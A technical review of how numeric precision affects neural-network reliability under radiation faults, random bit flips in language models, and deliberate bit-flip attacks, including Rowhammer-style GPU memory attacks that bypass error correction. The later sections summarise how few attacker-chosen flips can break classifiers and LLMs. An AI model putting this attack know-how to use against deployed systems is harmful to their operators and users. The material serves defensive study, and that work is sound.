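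The INT8 version completed over six times as many runs between errors as the FP32 version. Its smaller cross-section accounts for a factor of 3.6 and its higher speed for the rest. This comparison includes harmless errors, and if only wrong answers were counted, the advantage would be a factor of about 2.8.

In a second test, Libano and colleagues kept the network and its 8-bit precision the same and changed only the number of circuits working in parallel. One design had a single processing element per layer, and the other had enough to do all of a layer's operations at once. The parallel design used 130 times the resources and had 133 times the cross-section. Because it was also more than 1,000 times as fast, it completed over seven times as many runs between errors. Any count based on the stored weights would be the same for both designs.

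Which chip is more reliable depends on the workload. In these tests, whenever an image produced a wrong output, rerunning it did too. A fault that occurs while the chip is idle will therefore make the next output wrong. If a camera takes a fixed number of pictures per hour, the parallel chip would be idle most of the time, and its 133 times larger cross-section would matter more than its speed. The same objection applies, less strongly, to the speed advantage of INT8.

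The manufacturing process also affected sensitivity. The same INT8 circuit was about ten times as sensitive on an older chip with 28-nanometre transistors as on a 16-nanometre one, a larger difference than that between any two of the precisions.

In an earlier study, *Understanding the Impact of Quantization, Accuracy, and Radiation on the Reliability*, Libano, Wilson and colleagues (2020) gave the convolutional layers of a digit classifier binary weights and left its other layers at full precision. The 39% reduction in sensitivity that Breier and colleagues cite comes from this study and is an estimate, not a beam measurement. The researchers injected about 11 million faults into the FPGA, found the proportion that changed the output, and multiplied it by the number of bits that mattered to the design and by the manufacturer's cross-section per bit.

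The share of errors that changed the answer rose from 26% to 38%. Combining this with the smaller cross-section leaves only 11% fewer wrong answers due to radiation. Clean accuracy meanwhile fell from about 93% to 88%. To weigh the two effects, Libano and colleagues derived a formula for the average number of runs before a wrong answer from any cause:

a / (1 + σft − a),

where a is the clean accuracy. At sea level σft was about 10⁻²⁰ for these networks, so radiation made no noticeable difference. The original network averaged 13 to 14 runs before a mistake and the binary one 7 to 8. By their calculation, even a network with 99.99% accuracy would have to worry about radiation only when σft reached about 10⁻⁵. For a device on the ground, then, quantisation that costs any accuracy is a poor way to protect a network from neutrons.

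Precision determines how many of a GPU's fixed circuits a calculation uses. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) multiplied large matrices on an NVIDIA V100 in a neutron beam. They found that undetected errors were about twice as frequent in FP32 as in FP16, which they attribute to FP32 using twice the resources.

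The pattern changed when the calculation ran on the GPU's tensor cores, which are circuits built for matrix multiplication. On the V100 these compute in FP16, so the GPU must first convert FP32 inputs. The error rate for FP32 inputs was then about 20% higher than when the ordinary circuits did everything in FP32. The multiplication used fewer bits, but the conversion used more of the chip. On Intel's Xeon Phi processors, 32-bit code can also have a higher error rate than 64-bit code, because the compiler treats the two formats differently.

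Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also tested YOLOv3, a network that detects objects in images. FP16 again had a lower error rate than FP32, and 21% of its errors changed the detections, compared with 27% for FP32. On the FPGA, by contrast, FP16 errors were more harmful. Error-correcting codes protected the GPU's caches and registers throughout the V100 tests, so most errors must have started in other circuits.

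### Faults outside the stored weights

Simulations that flip bits in stored weights leave out all such faults. In most FPGAs the largest omission is the configuration memory, which determines how the circuits are connected and what each one computes. A flip there can break a connection or change a logic function, and the altered circuit then processes every input wrongly until someone reloads the configuration.

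To avoid the problem, Nijsink and colleagues used an FPGA that keeps its configuration in flash memory, which neutrons don't upset. They also made three copies of the circuits for communication and control, so that a fault in one copy would be outvoted. Their spiking network, in which neurons exchange brief pulses, lost accuracy abruptly in two of six four-hour runs. When they simulated flips in the weight memory at the measured rate, the decline was mostly gradual. They suspect the sudden drops came from faults elsewhere in the processor.

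Faults in control logic can also stop a network from producing any output. In Libano and colleagues' FPGA tests, the circuit that steps through the calculation sometimes got stuck, and such crashes made up 10% to 20% of the total cross-section. They expect the crash rate to be the same at every precision, because quantisation shrinks the arithmetic circuits and not the control logic, but they saw too few crashes to test this. If they are right, lower precision can't reduce the failure rate below the crash rate. That limit may be high on GPUs, where Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that crashes and hangs outnumbered undetected errors in every network they tested.

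A single fault can also corrupt many results. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and one scheduler directs each group. In the beam, most faults that affected a matrix multiplication corrupted more than one number in the result. Some corrupted several numbers along a row or column, which can happen when many calculations share one wrong input. Others corrupted a rectangular block, which Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues trace to faults in scheduling or coordinating threads. Error-correcting codes remove most of the single-number and line errors but not the block errors, which are potentially the most harmful to a network.

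On an older GPU, switching on the error-correcting codes reduced undetected errors in YOLOv1 by 21%, but the share of those errors that changed the detections rose from 8% to 61%. Together, these figures would mean that six times as many errors changed the detections with the codes on as with them off. Correcting flipped bits shouldn't cause such an increase, so the exact shares are doubtful, although it is plausible that the codes remove mainly harmless errors.

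These grouped faults can change the result of a comparison between precisions. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected faults into the results of individual GPU instructions while YOLOv3 was running. Single bit flips altered the network's output about three times as often in FP16 (9.3% of trials) as in FP32 (2.9%). When they also included trials that replaced one result with a random value, or results across all 32 threads with random values or zeros, the rates were nearly equal, at 27.6% in FP16 and 25.7% in FP32.

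The mixture also produced critical errors more often than single flips did, by a factor of 3.5 in FP16 and 8.7 in FP32, which brought the simulation close to the beam results. Some of that agreement may be luck, because the researchers injected equal numbers of each kind of fault instead of matching their natural frequencies, and they used images that had already led to critical errors in the beam.

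Flips in stored weights can be correlated too, because one particle may upset several neighbouring memory cells. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, simulated strikes that each flip one or more adjacent bits. About a third of the strikes flipped more than one bit, and the average was 2.65. All their networks stored weights in INT8, so the results do not compare precisions, but the effect on shorter weights can be calculated. A run of eight flips affects an average of 1.9 weights at 8 bits and 2.75 at 4 bits. At either precision, the expected squared damage is the same as for eight scattered flips, but it is concentrated in fewer weights.

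Bursts do more to weaken error correction, because the usual code can repair only one flip per word. Ma and Bloom tested such a code with the bits of each word spread out in memory, a standard precaution against bursts. With the code, the memory could accumulate 1.62 times as many flips as without it before the network's prediction error rose by 5%, but only 1.07 times as many before the error rose by 50%.

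## Random faults in large language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small image classifiers, which choose one answer from a fixed list. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) point out that neural networks' reputation for tolerating random faults rests mainly on classifiers. A large language model has billions of weights and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one error can spread through the rest of the answer.

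Researchers injected more than 13 million faults into language models, mostly of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and scores fell by 2.28% on average. Scores fell by 1.65% on multiple-choice questions and by 3.2% on tasks with written answers. Multiple-choice questions resemble image classification, since a fault can change the model's scores for the options without changing which option comes first. In one maths problem with a written answer, a fault turned a plus sign into a minus sign in the second step, and the model carried the mistake through to a wrong final answer.

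### One flip per run

*Not All Errors Are Equal*, by Huang and colleagues, tested three open models: Phi-3.5-mini, Google's Gemma 7B and a 7-billion-parameter chat model from DeepSeek. It used thirteen tasks covering reasoning, languages other than English, mathematics and programming. Each run flipped one bit, either in an activation just after the model computed it or in a stored weight just before the model used it. The main tests used FP16 and repeated each setting ten times per question.

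Averaged over the three models, the losses were small, at most 4.2 points on a multiple-choice task and 5 points on a task with written answers. Faults in weights did more harm than faults in activations when the answer was long, because a wrong activation affects one pass through the network and a wrong weight affects every pass. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the average score was 42.4% without faults. It fell to 40.2% with a fault in an activation while the model was reading the question, and to 38.2% with a fault in a weight.

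Depth had a different effect in Phi than in the small networks of Bacellar and colleagues, where more layers made faults more harmful. When Huang and colleagues flipped activations in Phi, accuracy on the ARC science questions was between 81.3% and 82.2% for faults in any of the first 29 of its 32 blocks of layers, and about 80.3% for faults in the last three. Later layers evidently shrink the errors that reach them, and an error that starts near the end passes through fewer layers. Language models also rescale their activations in every block, which probably helps.

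The position of the flipped bit mattered far more than the layer. On BoolQ, flips in the top exponent bit cut Phi's score from 84.0% without faults to 62.8%, far below the score for any other position. The highest score for a single position was 92.9%, but a random fault should not improve a model by nine points, so these results must contain a lot of noise.

Even so, these results fit the rest of the data well. A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 16, so if only those flips did harm, the average loss would be a sixteenth of 21.2 points, or 1.3 points. In the main tests, random activation faults at the same stage lowered Phi's accuracy on BoolQ by that amount. The top exponent bit could therefore account for the entire average loss.

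Sun and colleagues' results suggest that flips in the top exponent bit also cause most of the damage when faults hit weights. They assumed that error-correcting codes repair single flips in memory, so they flipped two random bits in one weight. With 16 bits per weight, two flips hit the top exponent bit 12.5% of the time. These faults lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model running in BF16, by 13.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. That is about the drop expected if every flip of the top exponent bit ruined the answer and the other flips had almost no effect.

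The pattern also holds for permanent faults. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) describes tests of a language, an image and a speech model with bits stuck at 0 or 1 in 1% of the numbers. Faults in the lowest mantissa bits remained harmless in both cases.

However, counting one fault per run hides the effect of model size. Sun and colleagues found no clear relation between size and resilience in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, but at a fixed bit error rate, the largest would receive about 21 times as many flips as the smallest. A similar problem affects mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Huang and colleagues found that a weight fault lowered the ARC score of a mixture-of-experts version of Phi by 0.7 points and that of the ordinary version by 1.4 points, but the mixture-of-experts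 version has eleven times as many weights for faults to hit.

### The ranking of number formats

Huang and colleagues also ranked formats by how well a model recovers from a fault. Quantised integers came first, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. The table shows this ranking alongside the properties of the top exponent bit.

| Rank | Format | Bits per number | Chance that a random flip hits the top exponent bit | Effect of that flip on a typical weight |
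|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quantised integers | Not stated | No exponent | None |
| 2 | FP16 | 16 | 1 in 16 | Multiplies it by 65,536 |
| 3 | FP32 | 32 | 1 in 32 | Multiplies it by 2¹²⁸ |
| 4 | BF16 | 16 | 1 in 16 | Multiplies it by 2¹²⁸ |

The number of bits can't explain this order, because FP16 comes second and BF16 last even though both have 16 bits. FP32 has twice as many bits as BF16 and still does better. Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness of BF16 to its large exponent field, which is consistent with the better result for FP16, whose exponent field is smaller.

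Exponent size doesn't explain the difference between BF16 and FP32, because their exponent fields are the same size. FP32's advantage probably comes from counting one flip per run, as in Gracia-Morán and colleagues' small robot network, where BF16 did clearly worse than FP32 per flip but slightly better per bit.

Huang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the ranking and don't state the width of the integers. Their only detailed integer results are for a model that ran one type of layer in INT8. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of quantisation more directly. They quantised Qwen2.5-7B to 8 and 4 bits with GPTQ, a common method for language models, and flipped two bits in one weight as before. Both quantised versions kept nearly 100% of their fault-free scores on four multiple-choice tests, while the BF16 version lost substantially more. This contradicts Karamat and colleagues' claim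 that quantisation amplifies the effect of a flip, at least for models that start out in BF16.

Both versions stayed so close to their fault-free scores that the test could not have revealed a difference between them, so it doesn't show that 4 bits are better than 8.

### Faults that no weight format prevents

Besides multiplying weights and activations, a GPU has to work out where each number is in memory and where each result should go. *Not All Errors Are Equal* leaves out faults in these address calculations, but *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* includes them.

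For that study, the researchers ran two sizes each of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, from 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters, on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. Their tool picked a random instruction executed by the GPU and flipped one bit in a register the instruction used. They then recorded whether the program crashed, finished with at least one wrong token, or gave the normal output.

A single fault caused a crash or a wrong token in 21.7% of runs, averaged over the six models. Eight faults did so in 85.6%. If faults acted independently, 0.783⁸, or 14%, of runs would survive eight of them and 86% would fail. The faults therefore did not noticeably reinforce or cancel one another.

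The table gives the results by bit position, with the 32 bits of a register numbered from 0.

| Flipped bit | Crashes | Wrong output without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 17% on average | Below 1% |
| 16 to 28 | 17% to 33% | 0.3% to 1.15% |
| 30, the top exponent bit of an FP32 number | 18% to 30% | Up to 24% |

The top exponent bit again stands out as a source of silent errors. In one case, flipping it turned an intermediate result of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flips in the adjacent sign bit caused far fewer silent errors.

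Crashes depended much less on the position of the flipped bit. More than 90% of them came from causes such as out-of-range or misaligned memory addresses, invalid register numbers and illegal operands. An address is an integer that specifies a location in memory, and flipping any of its bits can cause a crash. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 doesn't protect it. Some address faults cause silent errors instead of crashes. Of 200 silent errors that the researchers traced, 11% came from reading or writing the wrong place in memory and the other 89% from wrong numerical values.

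Most single faults did no damage because the most common instructions, which add numbers and multiply matrices, were among the least vulnerable. The most vulnerable were shifts, logical operations and address calculations, which are rare in a language model.

Some numbers in the calculation keep a higher precision even when the weights are stored at a lower one. GPUs add up the products of INT8 numbers in 32-bit registers, and *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes fault injections into these sums. The product of two INT8 numbers is at most 2¹⁴ in size, so a sum of 4,096 products is at most 2²⁶. Flipping bit 30 changes the sum by 2³⁰, 16 times the largest value it could normally reach. Integers therefore limit the damage from a bit flip much more tightly in a weight than in a sum.

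### Rare collapses in INT8 models

Average scores can also hide occasional runs that fail completely. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, stored the weights of OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, in INT8, flipped each bit with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴, and measured perplexity on text from Wikipedia. A perplexity of 30 means that the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely tokens.

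In most of Liu and Chen's 500 trials, perplexity stayed close to normal. In 26 trials it rose above 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442. Each trial flipped about 200,000 bits. To test whether the collapses were the combined effect of many small errors, Liu and Chen narrowed down the flips in representative failed trials and replayed individual ones. Some single flips were enough to reproduce a collapse.

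Their data allow a rough estimate of how many such bits there are. If every collapse came from one critical bit, a failure rate of 5.2% implies an average of 0.053 critical flips per trial. Dividing this by the flip rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per bit gives about 180 critical bits among the model's 680 million. A single random flip would hit one about once in four million tries, so an experiment with a few thousand single flips would almost certainly miss them all.

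The flips that Liu and Chen traced had something in common. All of them hit weights that multiply the same input, channel 706. In one layer, this input reached a size of about 6, while its neighbours typically stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. If input xⱼ passes through a weight that has changed by Δw, the output changes by

Δy = xⱼ × Δw.

The same flip therefore does at least 30 times as much damage in a weight attached to channel 706 as in a typical weight. Language models often have a few such outlier channels.

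In the integer theorem of Bacellar and colleagues, each input contributes its square to the expected squared error. Channel 706 contributes 36 at its peak, while the layer's other 767 inputs contribute at most about 31 in total if all stay within 0.2 of zero. Channel 706 can thus account for more than half of the expected squared error, although only one weight in 768 is attached to it. Most trials miss the worst bits in that small group of weights, but the few that hit one fail badly.

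Liu and Chen ran 1,000 trials on each of four larger INT8 models at the same error rate.

| Model | Flips per trial | Trials with perplexity above 100 | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 2 | 226 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 |
| Llama 2 7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 |

The last two models have nearly the same size, precision and number of flips, but one failed 34 times as often. None of the three views on precision predicts this difference, which must come from what the models learned.

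The proposed remedy is also a test of the mechanism. Liu and Chen multiply a layer's inputs by a rotation matrix Q and its weights by the transpose of Q. In exact arithmetic the layer computes the same result, because

(XQ)(QᵀW) = XW.

The rotation spreads the large value over many channels. For example, it can turn the pair (6, 0) into (4.2, 4.2), and repeating this step spreads the value further. With the rotation, none of the four models failed in 1,000 trials, and the highest perplexity was 15.5. For three of them, this is weak evidence that the rotation helps, since they had failed only once or twice without it. But Qwen2.5-7B had failed 34 times without it, at the same precision and error rate.

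A rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared inputs, so if the range of the weights also stays the same, the integer theorem predicts the same expected error before and after. Yet the collapses disappeared after the rotation. The rotation may also have narrowed the range somewhat. Still, expected squared error evidently doesn't predict the risk of collapse well, because a few enormous errors can produce the same value as many small ones.

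### How much safer INT8 is than BF16

Integers retain their advantage over floating-point numbers despite rare collapses. The same method used for OPT-125M gives an estimate of about 115 critical bits among 52 billion for Qwen2.5-7B in INT8. In BF16, Sun and colleagues' maths results suggest that almost every weight has a critical bit, for a total of about 6.5 billion.

The INT8 estimate leaves out the scales, which Liu and Chen kept free of faults. They used one FP32 scale for each output of a layer. Qwen2.5-7B has about 1.4 million of these, and a flip in the top exponent bit of any of them could ruin the model. The scales would therefore contribute far more critical bits than the weights.

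At p = 10⁻¹⁰, the lowest rate that Wen and colleagues give for on-chip memory, the BF16 model would have a 48% chance of at least one critical flip. The INT8 model would have a chance of about 1 in 7,000, nearly all of it from the scales. These figures are rough, partly because one is based on wrong answers to maths problems and the other on perplexity, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even with considerable error. It also fits the results for Llama 3.2, which had severe losses in BF16 at p = 10⁻⁸ in *RangeGuard* but collapsed only once in 1,000 trials in INT8 at a rate 30,000 times higher.

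INT8 language models tolerate random faults less well than the best image classifiers. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, tested ten language models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters. Without protection, all ten collapsed at every tested error rate of 1% or higher. At a 1% error rate, the 8-bit classifiers of Stutz and colleagues still recognised 68% of images with ordinary training and 93% with tightly clipped weights.

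The range of the weights may be part of the reason. Ren and colleagues found that every language model they examined had a few columns in which one weight was much larger than its neighbours. If a quantiser sets its range by the largest weight, these outliers widen that range. But image classifiers also have fewer layers and an easier task, so comparing them with language models can't isolate the cause.

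### Formats with little or no evidence

The evidence that 4-bit integers are robust is weaker than Sun and colleagues' result suggests. On each of four multiple-choice tests, they ran 100 questions 1,000 times each, flipping two bits per run, for a total of 400,000 runs. If critical bits were as rare in the 4-bit model as in the INT8 version of Qwen2.5-7B, there would be only about a 0.2% chance that any of these runs hit one. The runs show that ordinary flips are harmless in 4-bit weights, but they can't rule out rare collapses. Sun and colleagues also injected no faults into the shared scales.

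Ren and colleagues report a small result in the other direction. Flipping one selected bit in Llama 3 8B raised perplexity by 0.06% in a 4-bit version and 0.01% in BF16. The flip changed 70 weights in the 4-bit version and one in BF16. Both effects are negligible, and a single selected flip is weak evidence about random ones. No published test appears to have raised the bit error rate step by step in a 4-bit language model and compared the result with the same model at 8 bits.

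There seems to be no published test of random bit flips in the weights of an FP8 language model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), the closest work, compares FP8 with FP16 and BF16, but it studies permanent GPU faults during training, so its results may not apply to random flips in a trained model.

No such test appears to exist for MXFP4 or NVFP4 either. In the nearest one, by Zhang and colleagues, all the language models with shared exponents failed above a fault rate of 10⁻⁸. Their processor used longer mantissas and much larger blocks than these formats do, and they injected faults into its circuits as well as its memory.

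The 4-bit values themselves should be fairly safe, because none can exceed 6 times the block's scale. Flipping the upper exponent bit can turn 1.5 into 6, and the worst sign flip turns 6 into −6. The main danger is in the scales, and only an experiment could show how often a bit flip in a scale ruins the whole model.

Ternary language models, whose weights can be only −1, 0 or +1, also lack a published random-fault test. In ordinary two-bit storage, a bit flip would change a weight by at most 2, even if it produced the unused fourth code. This suggests that ternary models tolerate faults about as well as binary networks do, but Gao and colleagues tested binary versions of BERT only on sorting sentences into two classes, not on writing text, where one wrong token can affect the rest of the answer.

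## Flips chosen by an attacker

An INT8 language model with a hundred or so critical bits is fairly safe from random faults, because a random flip almost never hits one of them. But an attacker who can choose which bit to flip needs to find only one. Experiments with random flips measure the average damage per flip, so they are a poor guide to how much damage the worst flip can do.

Chosen flips do far more damage than random ones. An 8-bit image classifier that Stutz and colleagues trained without clipping had an error of 32% after about 440,000 random flips. When they chose the flips to do as much harm as possible, 320 raised the error to 91%, which is no better than guessing. Language models behave similarly. The INT8 models of Liu and Chen rarely collapsed under random flips, even millions of them, but 2 to 18 chosen flips broke all eight models they attacked.

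Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, compared random and chosen flips of sign bits only. Many of their 48 ImageNet classifiers kept their accuracy after as many as 100,000 random flips, but two chosen flips removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy. Two chosen flips also cut the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts language model, from 78% to zero, although mixture-of-experts models had been comparatively robust to a random fault in one weight.

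Flipping a weight's sign doesn't change its magnitude, so a weight between −R and R stays in that range, however small R is. Restricting weights to a narrow range therefore can't guarantee that the network will tolerate a flip.

An attacker can also choose flips that all push a neuron's sum in the same direction, whereas the effects of random flips partly cancel. If each flip moves the sum up or down by the same amount d, k chosen flips move it by kd, while k random flips typically move it by about d√k. Thirty chosen flips then change the sum about as much as 900 random ones, even in a format where no bit matters more than any other.

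Lower precision also loses its simplest advantage, because the number of flips an attacker can make doesn't shrink with the model's memory.

### BF16 and INT8 language models

In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) attacked seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and on SST-2, a set of sentences to classify as positive or negative, where guessing gives 50%. This gave 14 runs for each format. They did two sets of runs on the INT8 models, one in which the attack could change only the INT8 weights and one in which it could also change the parameters that quantisation had left in floating point, such as the biases.

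| Open to attack | Runs in which one flip was enough | Accuracy after that flip | Single flips that would do, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 model | 14 of 14 | 0% | 33.5 |
| INT8 weights only | 11 of 14 | 0% to 8% | 2 |
| INT8 weights and the remaining floating-point parameters | 14 of 14 | 0% to 15% | 6 |

Accuracy can fall below the level of guessing because a broken model often fails to give a valid answer at all.

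According to the paper's abstract, one flip is enough in both formats, but the INT8 weights needed more than one in three runs. Qwen3-4B needed three flips on SST-2, which reduced its accuracy to 0%. Gemma 3 12B needed five on MMLU, which reduced its accuracy to 4%, and seven on SST-2, which reduced it to 43%. With only 100 test questions, 43% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

Gemma's resistance disappeared when the attack could also flip bits in the floating-point parameters. One flip was then enough on both tasks, and on MMLU the researchers found 22 flips that were each enough on their own, the same number as in the BF16 version. Most of this model's weak points may therefore lie in parameters that INT8 quantisation leaves in floating point. Guo and colleagues consider the test that includes these parameters more realistic, since a deployed model contains them too.

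The numbers in the last column are minimum counts. The researchers tested only 100 candidate flips at a time and excluded any flip that would take a weight outside the range of values already present in its layer. In BF16, this exclusion rules out nearly every flip of a top exponent bit. This is why they reported only eight critical bits for Qwen2.5-7B in BF16, although the results for random faults suggested billions.

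Because of the exclusion, the altered weight in each BF16 model that collapsed still had an ordinary value for its layer. Removing the exponent, or narrowing the range to fit the weights, would therefore not have prevented the collapse by itself.

Still, the INT8 models had fewer critical bits. In a later paper, *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026), the same researchers explain that an INT8 value stays within a fixed range whichever bit flips, so an attacker typically needs more flips. That can't be the whole reason, because the BF16 flips in *SBFA* had to stay within a range too. But the two ranges may have differed. The INT8 software normally gives each row of weights its own scale, so the largest weight in the row limits how large a flipped weight can be, whereas a flipped BF16 weight only had to stay within the range of the whole layer.

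The study didn't test attacks on 4-bit versions of the seven models, so it doesn't show whether going below 8 bits would help further.

These results all depend on how good the attack was. When an attack succeeds, we know that the number of flips it used is enough to do the damage, but we learn very little when it fails. After an earlier group flipped 500 sign bits in Qwen-1.8B, a small FP32 model, the model still had 94% accuracy on SST-2. Guo and colleagues reduced the same model's accuracy to zero with one flip. Random-fault experiments don't have this weakness, because more trials make the estimate of the average more precise.

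### Binary weights as a defence

With binary weights, every bit flip in a layer changes a weight by the same amount, so an attacker gains less by choosing which bits to flip. Zhezhi He, Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues proposed binarisation as a defence for this reason in 2020. According to Stutz and colleagues, He's team reported that an attacker needed 541 flips to break a binary version of ResNet-20, a small image classifier.

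Several of the same researchers, including He and Rakin, defeated the defence within the year. Their stronger attack, described in *T-BFA* (2020), made the network assign every image to one class. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%, the same as guessing, with far fewer flips.

| ResNet-20 | Clean accuracy | Flips needed by the earlier attack | Flips needed by the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
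| 8-bit | 91.9% | 28 | 5.2 |
| Binary | 88.24% | 541 | 35.5 |

The targeted attack succeeds with so few flips partly because they all shift the output towards the same wrong answer. Errors in different directions would interfere with one another.

Binarisation still offered some protection. The binary network needed about seven times as many flips as the 8-bit one, down from about 19 times under the earlier attack. But 35 flips is a small number for a defence that lowers clean accuracy by nearly four points, and the original figure of 541 had overstated the network's security by a factor of about 15.

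*RA-BNN* (2021) nevertheless described binarisation as the most effective defence tried so far, ahead of grouping the weights into clusters and making the model larger. Galil and colleagues later reported that a binarised ResNet-18 lost 90% of its accuracy after five flips. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 35, because the network and the attack were different, but it shows that a few well-chosen flips can still do serious damage when all flips are the same size.

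### Training against chosen flips

Stutz and colleagues instead kept the precision at 8 bits. During training, they repeatedly flipped a limited number of bits, chosen to do harm, and adjusted the weights so that the network would also work with those flips. They compared this with two simpler methods, clipping the weights at 0.05 with and without random bit flips during training. The table gives the error on CIFAR-10 under the strongest of many attacks.

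| Training method | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.89% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
| Clipping | 5.34% | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
| Clipping and random flips | 5.42% | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| Clipping and chosen flips | 5.54% | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |

At 320 flips, the full method reduces the error from 91% to 26% without changing the number of bits, and it raises the clean error by only 0.65 points. Most of that reduction comes from clipping and training on random flips, which together bring the error down to 34%. At 160 and 480 flips, this simpler combination does slightly better than training on chosen flips.

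Training with random flips helps surprisingly well here, since training image classifiers on randomly altered images generally gives little protection against alterations chosen by an attacker. Stutz and colleagues point out that their random training was extremely harsh. At p = 2% it flips about 880,000 bits at a time, including 110,000 most significant bits, while the attacks flip at most 640. A network that has learned to spread its decisions over enough weights to survive that many random flips is also harder for an attacker to break.

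The protection has limits. At 640 flips, every version of the network performs close to chance. Training against more than 160 chosen flips didn't help on CIFAR-10, because the task became too hard to learn. TinyImageNet is a harder set of photographs, with about 37% error without flips. There, the method lowered the error under 160 flips from 99.8% to 61%, but under 240 flips the error was 98%.

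The choice of normalisation had an even larger effect than the training method. Stutz and colleagues normally used group normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using only the image being processed. Under the earlier attack with 160 flips, a clipped network with group normalisation had an error of 15%, compared with 89% for one with the more common batch normalisation, which relies on statistics stored during training. Both networks stored their weights in 8 bits with the same clipping limit.

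They also give a rough comparison with binarisation. The earlier attack needed an average of 2,253 flips to break their 8-bit network trained on random flips, compared with 541 reported for the binary ResNet-20. The network with more bits per weight was harder to break, but the two also differed in size and design, so the fourfold gap may not be due to training alone.

Retraining a language model takes a lot of compute, but the rotation that Liu and Chen used against random collapses requires no retraining. With this rotation, six of the eight models tested kept their perplexity below 100 through all 100 chosen flips. OPT-125M passed 100 after 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B after 99. A simpler rotation, designed to make quantisation more accurate rather than to stop attacks, did equally well on five of the eight models.

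The rotation slows a model by 5% to 14% while it processes its prompt, and by up to 10% while it generates text. It also protects only the INT8 weights of the main layers, not the scales, the normalisation parameters or the word embeddings. Liu and Chen cite work showing that an attacker who targets the scales can get around existing defences, and Gemma's results in *SBFA* suggest that the omission is serious.

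### Results on real hardware

Most of these attacks changed bits in software, so they don't show whether an attacker could flip the right ones in a working machine. *T-BFA* included a test on an ordinary computer, where flipping two bits in memory reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-20 from about 92% to 20%.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They corrupted five ImageNet classifiers in FP16, one flip at a time. The result depended almost entirely on which field of the number the flip hit. A flip in the top exponent bit reduced the average accuracy from 71.26% to 0.08%, while a flip in the mantissa left it at 71.24%.

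These are the worst results from 50 attempts per network, each with the flip in a different weight, but about eight attempts were enough to destroy nearly all the accuracy. In FP16, the attacker therefore has to choose the right bit but hardly has to choose the weight. The FP32 versions of the networks suffered little because none of the flips the researchers could produce fell on the top exponent bit. They expect a longer search would have found such a flip, so the result doesn't show that FP32 is safer. They did not attack integer networks.

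NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by advising customers to turn on error-correcting codes, which its workstation and data-centre cards have supported for several generations, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. On the A6000, the codes use about 6.5% of the memory and slow machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. They stopped this attack, which produced only single flips.

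A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, took control of a machine while error correction was on, by producing several flips within one protected word, which the code can't correct. They found such combinations of flips across four models of card, but they could switch error correction on only for the A6000 and had to estimate its effect on the rest. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* goes further than these tests when it says that the attack worked on all four. An attacker with full control of a machine can overwrite the weights directly, and no number format protects against that.

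NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among researchers, the company still recommends error correction but no longer presents it as a complete remedy. It now advises combining error correction with settings that isolate the computer's main memory from the graphics card. It also recommends watching for corrected errors and unexpected resets, and using data-centre cards where security matters most.

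## Analog hardware, where noise blurs values instead of flipping bits

A weight stored as the conductance of a single analog memory cell is always slightly wrong, but it has no top bit for a particle or an attacker to flip. Lower precision can also help against these small errors, though for a different reason than in digital memory.

### Computing with currents and light

The basic analog circuit is a grid of cells, each storing one weight as its conductance. The chip applies each input as a voltage to one row of the grid. The current through a cell equals the voltage times the conductance, so each cell multiplies an input by a weight. The currents in a column flow into one wire, which adds them. The grid computes all of a layer's sums at once without moving the weights. Converters turn digital inputs into voltages and the output currents back into digital numbers.

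Some designs add up electrical charge instead of current. Optical chips carry numbers as light, and in one design a detector turns each pair of light signals into a charge proportional to their product.

Analog hardware is attractive because it could use less energy. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, cite projections of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an NVIDIA A100 GPU for models that fit entirely on the chip.

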